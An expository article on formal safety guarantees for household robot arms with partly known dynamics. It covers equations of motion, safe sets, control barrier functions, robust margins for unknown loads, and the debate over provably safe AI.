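# Formal Safety Guarantees for General-Purpose Robot Arms with Partly Known Dynamics

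## Robot arms for varied tasks and what is unknown about their motion

A robot arm is a chain of stiff segments with a motor at every joint and a gripper or other tool at the far end. A formal safety guarantee for such an arm is a mathematical proof that, as long as its written assumptions hold, the arm will never reach a defined set of dangerous states, or will reach them with at most a stated probability. To write such a proof, an engineer needs the arm's dynamics, which are the equations that link motor commands to the motion of the arm and of whatever it touches. These equations are accurate for a bare arm in an empty room. When an arm works around people and picks up whatever is in front of it, the engineer has a trusted model of only part of the dynamics, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the part that nobody knows exactly.

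Companies already offer robots for this kind of work. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported on a San Francisco company that wants to sell a service in which humanoid robots clean cluttered, unpredictable homes. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) introduced a robot that, according to its maker, loads washers, folds towels, stocks shelves and chops vegetables, which presumably involves handling a knife.

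Quite a lot can go wrong when a robot arm clears a kitchen table after breakfast. The table might hold a half-full pot of hot coffee, some glasses, greasy plates, a bowl of raw eggs and a crumpled cloth. Someone might still be sitting there with the newspaper, reaching for the toast now and then.

| Harm | What has to stay within limits | What nobody knows exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the person | Distance to the person, or speed and force at contact | Where the person will move next |
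| Crushing an egg or a glass | Grip force, from above | How much force the object withstands |
| Dropping a plate | Grip force, from below | The plate's weight and how slippery its rim is |
| Spilling hot coffee | Tilt and acceleration of the pot | How full the pot is and how the coffee sloshes |

These limits can conflict. A grip firm enough to keep a plate from slipping can crack an egg. Braking hard keeps the hand away from a person nearby, but it can also throw coffee out of a pot it is carrying, possibly onto that person. Stopping when in doubt is therefore a poor rule when the hand holds something hot, though it is a decent one when the hand is empty.

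### The arm and its equation of motion

The textbook *Modern Robotics* (Lynch and Park, 2017) calls an arm's stiff segments links. The most common joints turn, like an elbow, or slide, like a drawer, and each adds one number to the description of the arm's posture. The posture of an arm with seven turning joints is described by seven angles, which engineers write as a list, q.

A typical joint contains an electric motor whose torque (turning force) is proportional to the current through it. The motor alone spins too fast and produces too little torque to drive the joint directly. Many motors reach 10,000 revolutions per minute without a load, so gears with a ratio of 100 or more reduce the speed and increase the torque. A sensor measures the joint's position, and a low-level controller, the innermost layer of software, compares the measurement with the target and corrects the torque about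 a thousand times a second.

Most arms on the market accept only target positions. In his MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake (2020) contrasts them with the few, such as the Kuka iiwa, that measure torque at the joints and accept torque commands. Even on the iiwa, Kuka's own controller always adds torque to cancel gravity and the effects of the gears, and brakes clamp every joint when the controller is off. Anyone who builds a safety layer on top of the manufacturer's software has to either trust that software or test it.

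The standard equation of motion is

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) = τ

where q̇ and q̈ are the speeds and accelerations of the joints and τ (tau) is the list of torques that the motors supply. It is Newton's "force equals mass times acceleration", rewritten for a chain whose parts drag each other along.

The term M(q)q̈ is the torque that goes into acceleration, and the mass matrix M depends on the arm's posture. Lynch and Park work through an arm with two links, each of length 1 with a mass of 1 at its end. The shoulder motor turns an inertia of 3 when the elbow is at a right angle. This inertia drops to 1.27 when the elbow is folded to 150 degrees, and the same formula gives 5 when the arm is straight. The matrix also has entries that couple the joints, because accelerating the elbow puts a load on the shoulder.

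The term C(q, q̇)q̇ contains the torques caused by the arm's current motion. If the elbow folds while the shoulder turns, mass moves inward and the arm tends to speed up, like a spinning skater pulling in her arms. The shoulder motor then has to brake to hold its speed. These torques grow with the square of speed, so they matter little unless the arm is moving fast.

G(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. It is largest when the arm reaches out horizontally, which is roughly what clearing a table requires.

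When the arm touches something, the term J(q)ᵀF is added to the left side. F is the force the gripper exerts on what it touches. The matrix J(q) relates joint speeds to the speed of the hand, and its transpose converts F into joint torques. F is zero in free air, but in contact it depends on the other object as much as on the arm. Lynch and Park state that no robot can control both motion and force in the same direction. For example, if the fingers close on an egg by a fixed distance, the egg's stiffness determines the force.

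To predict motion, an engineer solves the equation for the acceleration, q̈ = M(q)⁻¹(τ − C(q, q̇)q̇ − G(q)), and adds up the resulting motion over small time steps. An error in any term causes an error in acceleration, whose effect on position grows with the square of time. If the predicted acceleration of the shoulder is off by 0.5 radians per second squared and nothing corrects it, a hand 0.8 metres from the shoulder will be 8 millimetres from its predicted position after a fifth of a second and 20 centimetres from it after a full second. In practice, feedback from the joint sensors removes much of this error, which is why arms can work with imperfect models, but a safety proof must still account for the error that remains.

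### From one checked path to any instruction

A conventional factory arm avoids nearly all of these problems. It moves the same part along the same path all day, so an engineer can weigh the part once and test the path, first slowly and then at full speed. An error in the friction model hardly matters, because the engineer has already observed the motion. The arm stands behind a fence and stops when somebody opens the gate, so safety depends far more on the fence than on the dynamics model.

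The kitchen arm has no path to check until someone gives it an instruction. Many current general-purpose robots then generate the motion with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that also took in images and was trained to generate robot actions directly.

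*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study with a real UR5 arm, divides such a network into three parts. A vision encoder extracts features from the images, a backbone built on a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the control signals. Training adjusts all three parts together, so no engineer writes the steps in between. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, lists hand velocities, joint torques and small changes in the hand's position and orientation as possible outputs. The type of output matters for a proof because a torque enters the equation of motion directly, whereas a velocity command leaves the low-level controller to find the torque.

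Some designs put everything into one network. Others, as *VLAMotor* (2026) explains, use a planner to break a complex task into basic actions and pass them to a separate motion policy. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a VLA. Instead, a general vision-language model, GPT Astra, calls a library of ready-made skills on a humanoid robot, which tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without training for that environment. VLAs may therefore be temporary. This makes little difference to a safety proof, provided the proof constrains the commands and assumes nothing about their source.

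A safety guarantee should assume nothing about how a vision-language-action model (VLA) will behave, because the usual training does not guarantee safe behavior. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation of demonstrations as a core part of how VLAs learn, often combined with reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward), and notes that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently keep a system within its constraints.

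*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an announcement from Physical Intelligence, which lets others adapt its robot models, lists some of the difficulties the company's partners ran into: an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop, and a part that landed in the wrong position. Developers responded in much the same way each time, by recording demonstrations, training the model, trying it on the robot, and using the failures to decide what data to collect next. This is a sensible way to teach a robot to fold shirts, but a bad way to learn about dangers such as scalds, because the failure has to happen first.

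### Sorting the unknowns

The manufacturer knows the lengths of the links, the range of each joint, and the maximum torque and speed of each motor. These are the most reliable facts available, and the torque limit is especially useful because it caps how hard the arm can push and how quickly it can brake. But the figures still need checking. Tedrake warns that the files that describe commercial robots in simulation software contain surprising errors even in link lengths, that their inertia and friction values are often not accurate at all, and that some specify bodies that could not physically exist.

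Load, joint friction and delay belong in a middle group: nobody knows their exact values, but engineers can put limits on them.

The arm's rating limits the load (to 7 kilograms for the iiwa in Tedrake's notes), and the coffee pot could weigh anything up to that limit. Suppose it weighs 1 kilogram empty and 2.5 full, and the arm holds it 0.7 metres out from the shoulder. The gravity torque differs by about 10 newton-metres between the two cases. Software can narrow the range of possible weights by measuring torques while the arm moves the pot. *Fast Object Inertial Parameter Identification for Collaborative Robots* (2022) revisits a classic least-squares method by Atkeson, An and Hollerbach and describes a persistent difficulty with the whole approach, which is that the problem is ill-posed and many algorithms produce values that no real object could have. The estimate is also available only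 after the arm has begun to move the pot, so the first lift takes place with the full range of weights still possible.

Joint friction is hard to model accurately. Lynch and Park call any friction model "a gross attempt to capture average behavior", and they say friction can depend on the load on the bearings, the temperature and even how long a joint has been at rest. *Sensorless Four-Channel Control Architecture Using Inverse Dynamics Modeling for Human-Scale Bilateral Teleoperation* (2026) reports an attempt to fit several published friction models to a real arm. None compensated satisfactorily, and trying to capture the friction that holds a joint at rest often made the controller unstable, so the researchers kept only the friction term that grows with speed. Some weak constraints still hold for every gearbox. Tedrake observes that a gearbox never adds energy to the system, and that more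 current never produces less torque at the joint.

High gear ratios also make the load matter less. A ratio of 100 multiplies the motor's own inertia, as seen from the joint, by 10,000, and this constant part can be much larger than the part that varies with posture and load. Tedrake notes that the motor commands for an arm at full stretch holding a milk jug therefore differ less from those for an empty arm than one would expect. A higher ratio makes the motion easier to predict, but it also makes the arm hit harder at the same speed. When Lynch and Park add motors to their two-link arm and raise the gear ratio from 10 to 100, the inertia at the shoulder, with the elbow at a right angle, rises from about 4 to 16.5.

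Delay comes from cameras, computation and networks. Most of the early deployments that Physical Intelligence shows ran their models in the cloud, and some had trouble with network connectivity. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second. Engineers can at least cap the delay with a timer that stops the arm when no new command arrives, though the caveat about hot coffee still applies.

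Engineers know very little in advance about contact, soft objects and people. The contact force jumps from zero at a moment that depends on exactly where the glass stands. After that, it depends on stiffness and surface friction, which nobody has measured for this particular glass in its current, wet state. Soft objects are hard even to describe, because six numbers fix the position and orientation of a rigid plate, but no short list of numbers captures the shape of the crumpled cloth. Engineers also can't write an equation for how the person at the table will move. They have only a limit on how fast a human arm can move and the software's guess about whether the person will reach for the toast.

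Schoellig and colleagues model partly known dynamics as a sum, f̂ = f̂ₙ + f̂ₗ, where f̂ₙ holds the prior knowledge and f̂ₗ is a correction learned from data. The sum is rarely exact, so they treat the remaining error as a disturbance with either a hard limit on its size or a probability distribution. Any guarantee then depends on that limit or distribution being right.

### Completing the task, avoiding harm, and proving it

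A robot arm can put every dish in the sink and still shove someone's elbow or crack a glass on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety limits to existing simulated tasks without changing their success criteria. The limits included 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for objects the robot had no reason to move, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object in transit. Fifteen learned policies that completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks still broke a limit in 18 to 28 percent of runs.

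Setting the limits required judgement. Fan and colleagues drop the tilt limit when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack, since the task requires tilting it. Someone has to make such decisions for every kind of task before "dangerous state" has a definite meaning, and they can't be derived from a theorem. Fan and colleagues also state that their score measures compliance with the limits, not certified physical safety. Their scenes contain no people, and the limits use tilt as a proxy for spilling.

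An arm can build up a long record of avoiding harm, in simulation or in kitchens, without any proof that it will stay safe in situations it has not yet met. A proof covers all behavior that the equation and the stated limits allow, including behavior that no test has produced, but nothing outside them. An arm with a valid proof can therefore still hurt someone, for example if a pot is heavier than the proof allows for or if the list of harms left out scalding.

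A safety guarantee must also cover future motion because, as Schoellig and colleagues stress, a system can satisfy all its constraints now and already be unable to avoid violating them later. Control barrier functions are one tool for keeping it out of such states. For example, if a gripper is 20 centimetres from a person's face and approaching at 2 metres per second, an arm that can slow it by 5 metres per second squared needs 40 centimetres to stop, so it can no longer brake in time.

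## What a safety proof says and what it assumes

A proof has to classify states by what can still happen from them, and a state has to include speed as well as position. Otherwise, the proof can't rule out cases like the gripper that can no longer brake in time. For an arm with seven joints, a state x is a list of fourteen numbers, the seven joint angles q and the seven joint speeds q̇.

### Safe sets

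Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes two sets of states. The first contains every state that breaks no rule at that instant, meaning that the arm touches nothing it shouldn't and every joint is within its range. A safe set is a part of the first set in which some controller can keep the arm for all future time. For a given controller, the matching property is forward invariance, which means that every motion that starts in the set stays in it. Most safety proofs for robots show that some set is forward invariant and contains no dangerous state.

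Suppose an arm moves towards a wall at v = 1 metre per second, and its motors can slow it by at most u = 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2u) = 0.25 metres to stop. If it is 20 centimetres from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second even with full braking. The safe set therefore consists of the states in which the distance d to the wall is at least v²/(2u), not all the states in which the arm isn't touching the wall. At half a metre per second the arm must stay at least about 6 centimetres away, and at 2 metres per second at least 1 metre.

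School physics gives the answer here because there is one direction of motion and one fixed braking limit. A real arm's braking limit changes with its posture, speed and load, and the arm can approach many obstacles from many directions. Schoellig and colleagues describe a general method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It starts from the states that break a rule and works backwards to find every state from which the arm can no longer avoid them. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. The usual computation divides the states into a grid, which has 100 trillion cells with only ten values for each of the fourteen numbers that describe the arm's state.

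Engineers therefore approximate the safe set. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that all guarantees disappear if the computed set isn't exactly invariant. Shrinking the set doesn't necessarily help, because a smaller set inside the largest safe set can still fail to be invariant, for example if the arm has to leave the smaller set to brake. The exact safe sets that are easy to find tend to be of little use. An arm at rest in a permitted posture can stay there forever, so these rest states form an invariant set. But a controller that must always be able to return to one of them within a fraction of a second moves the arm slowly.

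Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate, for each posture and direction of motion of a six-joint arm, the highest speed from which the arm can still stop without breaking a rule. They then subtracted a margin. The computation grows exponentially with the number of joints, so for the full arm they calculated the set of states that allow a stop for only some of the joints, and required the others to be at rest in a fixed posture wherever the constraint applied. Their proof that the arm never violates its constraints assumes that every state in the learned set allows a stop and that the computer always finds the stopping motion in time. They say that the network comes with no theoretical guarantee.

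### The barrier condition

A control barrier function avoids the search through all future motions by replacing it with a test on the present moment. The test uses the dynamics in the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes and u is the command. For an arm under torque control, u is the list of joint torques τ. The term f(x) describes how the state changes if the motors supply no torque, including the motion the arm already has and the pull of gravity. The term g(x) describes how much difference each torque makes, and it contains the inverse of the mass matrix M(q).

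The barrier function h(x) assigns one number to each state. It is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the arm and the wall, a good choice is h = d − v²/(2u_max), where u_max is the braking limit. This is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. (While the arm moves away from the wall, h is just d.)

The function h is a control barrier function if, for every state in the set, the motors can deliver at least one command u that satisfies

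∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes over time under the command u. The gradient ∇h(x) lists how strongly h reacts to each state variable, and the bracketed expression is the rate at which those variables change. On the right, α is a function that is zero at zero and increases from there. Engineers often choose α(h) = γh, where the gain γ is a positive constant. The inequality then allows h to fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero.

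As Kim restates it, the theorem requires h to have a continuous gradient that does not vanish on the boundary of the set. If h is a control barrier function, then any controller that always picks a deliverable command satisfying the inequality makes the set forward invariant, provided its commands don't jump when the state changes slightly. When α(h) = γh, for example, the inequality keeps h from falling faster than γh, so after a time t it is still at least h(0)e^(−γt), which is positive whenever h(0) is positive.

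In the wall example, h changes at the rate v(a/u_max − 1) when the arm brakes with deceleration a. Full braking makes this rate zero, which satisfies the inequality everywhere in the set, so h passes the test. With γ = 2 per second and the arm still moving at 1 metre per second, the inequality works out as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Commands the inequality allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m | Speed up by at most 1 m/s², hold speed or brake |
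| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | Hold speed or brake |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or more |
| 0.25 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 2 m/s² |

### Picking the nearest allowed command

The inequality usually leaves many commands open, and a safety filter has to settle on one. The standard filter takes the desired command u_des, from whatever source, and solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

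The filter finds the command u closest to the desired one among those that satisfy the inequality. The quantity it minimises is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly enough to run inside a control loop. If a policy commands the arm to hold its speed half a metre from the wall, the filter substitutes braking at 1 metre per second squared, but it passes the same command unchanged when the arm is a metre away.

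An arm needs many such inequalities, since an elbow can hit someone as well as a hand. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, spread sample points over the surface of a seven-joint arm so that every spot on the surface is within a distance ε of a sample. They enlarge all obstacles by ε and prove that if the samples stay clear of the enlarged obstacles, the whole arm stays clear of the real ones. A wider spacing means fewer inequalities but a larger ε, which keeps the arm farther from every obstacle. At the widest spacings they tested, the quadratic program sometimes had no solution.

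The filter's optimisation program can have no solution when several inequalities conflict. A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the filter violate an inequality but adds a large penalty to the quantity it minimises. The program then always returns a command, but, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, forward invariance is no longer fully guaranteed.

A predictive safety filter does not need a formula for a large safe set. Before passing a command on, it searches for a backup motion from the state the command would produce to a small set known to be safe, such as the arm at rest. If it finds one, it lets the command through. Otherwise, it changes the command as little as possible to make a backup motion available. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as shifting effort from preparing the set in advance to planning during operation. For a nonlinear arm, that planning problem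 is considerably harder to solve than a quadratic program.

### Proofs that assume their conclusion

Kim accepts the barrier theorem but objects that researchers invoke it without showing that its conditions hold, above all that the motors can always deliver a suitable command. He illustrates this with a deliberately empty theorem: if a controller keeps the robot in a set, then the robot under that controller stays in the set. A paper that declares some function h to be a control barrier function without showing that it meets the conditions proves about as little.

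He therefore separates candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A candidate is any smooth function that is non-negative only in permitted states, and it is easy to write down. A common one is the squared distance to an obstacle's centre minus the square of the obstacle's radius. A candidate becomes valid once someone has shown that, in every state where the function is non-negative, some command within the real motor limits satisfies the inequality.

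In the wall example, one candidate is the plain distance d. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't include the command, because the motors affect the arm's position only by changing its speed. If v is large, nothing the motors do at that moment can make the inequality true. Kim gives the extreme example of a robot that is at the wall and moving towards it at the speed of light, yet still counts as safe under the empty theorem.

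The usual repair adds a second layer, which limits the approach speed v to γ times the distance and requires commands that keep the arm under this limit. The limit tightens as the arm gets closer, so an arm moving right at the limit has to slow down at a rate of γv. At 1 metre per second, a gain γ of 2 per second requires a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the most the motors can deliver, while a gain of 5 requires 5. With a gain of 5, the quadratic program therefore has no solution, the controller has no defined output and the theorem no longer applies. A low gain avoids this but makes the arm move slowly whenever it is near an obstacle, even when it could safely go faster. Kim's other remedy is to claim safety for fewer states, for example only for speeds below a cap that some other mechanism enforces.

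He also simulated 100 random trials per setting. A disc with inertia had to cross a ten-metre square with ten round obstacles, and could accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. One controller checked only that the disc's predicted position would be free two time steps, or a fiftieth of a second, ahead. It crashed in 87 to 93 percent of trials. A barrier filter with gains of 1 or 2 never crashed at any tested speed limit. The same filter with gains of 5 crashed in 50 to 82 percent of trials, depending on the speed limit.

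Kim doesn't treat the runs without crashes as proof that the low gains were valid. A crash can refute a claimed guarantee, but he argues that even a million successful trials can't rule out a crash on the next one. He notes that demonstrations in this field typically rely on between ten and a hundred trials.

His critique extends to learning. Many researchers train a policy with a penalty for violating the barrier inequality, and Kim calls the result "safety-informed", because a policy can still trade a penalty for a reward. He tested this with a simulated robot among moving obstacles, using 500 runs per setting. With 20 obstacles, the share of runs that ended in a collision was:

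| Training | Without a filter | With a barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Added barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter helped more than the penalty, but roughly one run in ten with the filter still ended in a collision, even though the textbook theorem for it guarantees none. Kim attributes this to two causes. The inequalities for many obstacles can be impossible to satisfy together within the robot's limits, and the computer issues commands at intervals (every tenth of a second here), while the theorem assumes continuous adjustment. The theorem also requires that commands don't jump. The solution of a quadratic program can jump when a different obstacle becomes the critical one, so this needs checking too.

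### Arms without inertia

Many published demonstrations use a kinematic model, in which the arm reaches any commanded joint velocity instantly, so the dynamics reduce to q̇ = u. Kim objects that this makes safety trivial among fixed obstacles. An arm with no inertia stays still when the command is zero, so it can always stay safe by stopping. When he simulated a three-joint arm under this model, neither the barrier filter nor the crude rule that had failed badly for the disc with inertia caused a collision in any trial.

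A paper can state its theorem for general dynamics, build a filter from the distance to obstacles, run it on an arm with a kinematic model, and report that the experiment supports the theorem, even though the experiment would have come out the same without it. Moving obstacles make the kinematic case harder, because a person can walk into an arm that is standing still. The proof then requires a limit on the person's speed and an arm that can get out of the way fast enough.

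Wilkinson and colleagues design their filter for the kinematic model. To justify this, they cite an earlier proof, from work on robotic food preparation, that guarantees for the kinematic model carry over to the full dynamics if the low-level controller accurately tracks the commanded velocity. This division of labour is reasonable, but how much the proof establishes depends on how "accurately" is defined.

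Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle and the arm's real approach speed never exceeds the commanded one by more than δ. Then h can fall at a rate of up to γh + δ, and one can prove only that h stays above −δ/γ. If δ is 0.1 metres per second and the gain γ is 2 per second, the arm might intrude by 5 centimetres. An engineer can compensate by adding a 5-centimetre margin around every obstacle. But the bound δ has to hold in every posture, with every load the arm might pick up, and during the most abrupt change of command the filter can produce.

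The last of these brings back the problem that the kinematic model left out. If the filter suddenly changes the commanded velocity from 1 metre per second to zero, the arm with the 2-metre-per-second-squared limit takes half a second to stop and travels 25 centimetres in the meantime, so the stopping distance is back as tracking error. To avoid this error, the filter must issue only velocity commands that the motors can follow, which for the wall again means that γv must not exceed the braking limit. Lunardi and colleagues handle the problem more directly by including the torque limits in the optimisation. Their planner calculates the joint torques that each planned acceleration requires and looks for motions that keep them within bounds.

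So the defence holds, but it replaces a claim about geometry with a claim about a particular controller and its motors, which someone has to establish by measurement or proof. Wilkinson and colleagues' definition of a barrier function also allows any velocity as a command. This causes no problem among fixed obstacles, because zero velocity is allowed, but when an obstacle moves, the definition can be satisfied by an escape faster than the joints can manage.

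### Worst-case, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

So far the braking limit has been an exact number. For an arm that has just picked up a coffee pot, it might be anything from 1.6 to 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance from 1 metre per second is 25 centimetres at a limit of 2, but just over 31 at 1.6. A proof can handle this unknown in several ways, which establish different things but are all called guarantees.

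| Kind of guarantee | Example of a claim | What it rests on | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Every stop from 1 m/s takes less than 32 cm | Braking never falls below 1.6 m/s² | One pot heavier than the limit allows for |
| Probabilistic | At most one stop in 10,000 takes longer | A probability distribution for load and friction | A distribution that understates rare, heavy loads |
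| Statistical | At least 95 percent of new stops take less | A sample of measured stops | New stops that don't resemble the measured ones |

A worst-case guarantee covers every value within the stated limits, including unlucky combinations that may never occur together. Schoellig and colleagues describe versions of reachability analysis, barrier functions and predictive filters that do this, for instance by treating the disturbance as an opponent who always makes the most harmful move. The price is caution. Wide limits shrink the safe set, and an arm with wide enough limits can't do anything useful. (Building a limit on model error into the barrier condition has the same effect.)

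Probabilistic guarantees allow the arm to move less conservatively, but the probability of leaving the safe set means little without the period it covers. A chance of one in a million per year of operation would be excellent. If the same chance applies to each command, and the controller issues a thousand commands per second, the arm will leave the safe set between three and four times an hour on average.

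Statistical guarantees are based on a sample and don't assume a particular distribution. Conformal prediction, for example, turns past prediction errors into an error bound with a stated coverage. An engineer who measures a few hundred emergency stops can state how far most future stops will go, provided they come from the same conditions as the sample. If all the measured stops used an empty gripper, the guarantee doesn't apply when the arm is carrying the coffee pot. The guarantee also covers a share of stops without identifying which ones, so the stops that overshoot might all happen near the same person.

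Reinforcement learning often uses a weaker formulation, in which training limits the expected total of some safety cost. Schoellig and colleagues note that this gives up strict invariance in exchange for performance on average. A policy that spills coffee once in a thousand runs can easily meet such a limit, and a spill onto someone's lap counts the same as a spill onto the table unless the safety cost assigns them different values.

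### Proofs for AI that acts in the physical world

Some AI safety researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The example of the arm and the wall has the same three parts on a small scale. The equation of motion with its braking limit is the world model, "never touch the wall" is the specification, and the barrier theorem, together with the check of its conditions, serves as the verifier.

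Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make an especially ambitious proposal that software carry a proof of its own compliance and that hardware check the proof before anything runs. Robots and drones would operate under "provable contracts", in which secure hardware verifies that each action meets a formal specification before the machine carries it out. They expect this to work even if the AI proposing the action is a black box, because checking a proof takes little computation and doesn't require trust in whoever found it, since even the most intelligent system can't prove a false theorem. The safety filter on an arm is similar in that the source of the desired command doesn't matter.

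Their argument depends on a claim about mathematics and on a claim about the world, that the behaviour of physical systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson (2024) disputes the second claim in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the models connecting those symbols to physical things are approximations, so one can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a machine's behaviour over short periods.

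His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified part of the design of its landing computer. The proof covered errors in that design, but not hardware faults such as a defective transistor, or the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the total risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave most of the risk in place. He also points to self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on them and have strong commercial reasons to want a proof of safety, but no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash.

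Two of Dickson's other objections apply especially to a kitchen arm. A proof needs the initial conditions, which for the arm include where the glass stands and whether the pot is full. Cameras and torque sensors can only estimate these, with some error. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine described in the proof matches the real one. The errors that Tedrake found in robot description files make this a practical concern.

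The other prominent critique is Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. It focuses on proposals to prove that a piece of DNA is harmless, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would require roughly a thousand years of progress in biology. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design a system from the start so that its safety is provable. He added that every engineering discipline already has models and design rules for this purpose, based on well-tested physics. This argument partly holds for robot arms. A manufacturer can choose brakes that clamp when the power fails, motors too weak to crush a hand, and a documented low-level controller, and each choice makes a proof easier. Design helps less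 with friction and contact. Fundamental physics doesn't provide a formula for the grip of rubber fingers on a greasy plate, so engineers have to measure it.

Martinez Suñe objects to how Dickson describes the target. He says the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself include probabilities of harm. This answers the charge that supporters promise perfection, although Tegmark and Omohundro do invite that charge when they write about what is "provably impossible". It doesn't settle where the probabilities come from, however, and a proven failure rate of one in a million is only as accurate as the distribution assumed in the proof.

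A model doesn't have to be exact to support a valid proof. It can be a sound over-approximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and possibly a lot that couldn't. The braking limit of 1.6 metres per second squared is an example, if it really is a lower limit. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses both Dickson's post and Hatfield-Dodds's talk, and the comments under it take up what is probably the main disagreement, which is whether such models can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. One commenter calls it "risible" to think they can. A comment there also asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

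For an AI that talks to people, that question may have no answer. The problem is easier for a robot arm. To avoid hitting someone, it needs limits on where a human body can be a fraction of a second from now, and these follow from how fast people can move, whatever they are thinking. But the model may still be too cautious to be useful. If a hand can move at 2 metres per second, a model that is sound for half a second has to treat everything within a metre of that hand as possibly occupied, which might include most of a breakfast table.

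Better theorem proving won't settle the matter. AI has become good at finding proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. Dickson had already granted that AI would help there, but argued that the difficulty lies earlier, in the model and the specification. In the arm's proof, the algebra for the wall takes a few lines, but the number 1.6 has to come from facts about brakes, gearboxes and coffee pots.

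Monitoring a robot arm while it runs can show whether the conditions of its safety guarantee still hold. For example, the arm can compare the torque it needs to lift a pot with the largest load that its proof allows for, and put the pot down if it is too heavy. The commenter who doubts the models also approves of monitoring an AI while it runs, but says it would be pointless for anyone who truly had a guarantee, which would be right only if the guarantee were unconditional.

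## Bounding the unknown part of the dynamics

The proof for the arm and the wall depended on one number, the weakest braking that the motors might deliver. A real arm has an unknown load, unknown friction and a delay all at once, so engineers usually gather everything the model leaves out into a single term, the remainder w:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w

The functions f and g come from the trusted model, and w is the difference between how the state actually changes and how the model predicts it will. An engineer needs an estimate ŵ of w and a bound E on its error, so that ‖w − ŵ‖ ≤ E. The estimate can be zero.

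### The barrier condition with a margin

The barrier function h really changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u + ŵ) + ∇h(x)·(w − ŵ)

A safety filter can calculate the first part for any command u. It can't calculate the second part, but that part never lowers the rate by more than ‖∇h(x)‖E, the steepness of h times the error bound. The robust barrier condition subtracts this worst case as a margin:

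∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u + ŵ) − ‖∇h(x)‖E ≥ −α(h(x))

A command that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the ordinary barrier condition for the real arm, for any w within its bound, so the barrier theorem still applies.

Suppose the model treats the arm and gripper as a 10-kilogram mass that the motors can brake with a force of 20 newtons, which gives the 2 metres per second squared of the wall example. The gripper now holds a 2-kilogram coffee pot that the model doesn't include. The moving mass is 20 percent larger, so the same force slows it by only 1.67 metres per second squared. From 1 metre per second, the arm needs 0.30 metres to stop instead of 0.25. A filter that uses the old model lets the arm get as close as 0.25 metres to the wall at this speed, and even with full braking from there, the arm hits the wall at about 0.4 metres per second.

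The pot reduces the effect of every braking command by a sixth, so the remainder reaches 0.33 metres per second squared at full braking. Subtracting a margin isn't enough here, because with the old h, the robust condition at the edge of the safe set requires braking at 2.33 metres per second squared, which the motors can't deliver. The engineer also has to shrink the safe set by building the weaker braking into the barrier function, h = d − v²/(2 × 1.67). At 1 metre per second and with a gain γ of 2 per second, the filter then allows the following commands.

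| Distance to the wall | Exact model | Up to 20 percent more mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | Speed up by at most 1 m/s² | Speed up by at most 0.67 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | Hold speed or brake | Command at least 0.2 m/s² of braking |
| 0.50 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or more | Command at least 1.2 m/s² |
| 0.30 m | Brake at 1.8 m/s² or more | Command the full 2 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | Brake at the full 2 m/s² | Too late |

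The same pot matters far more when the arm moves down towards the table. Suppose the 20 newtons are what the motors have left after holding up the arm itself. The pot weighs nearly 20 newtons, so almost no force remains for braking, and in theory the arm needs about 16 metres to stop. In another direction, the same two unmodelled kilograms add only 5 centimetres to the stopping distance, so the bound has to hold for every direction and posture the arm might use.

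### Parameter ranges and adaptive control

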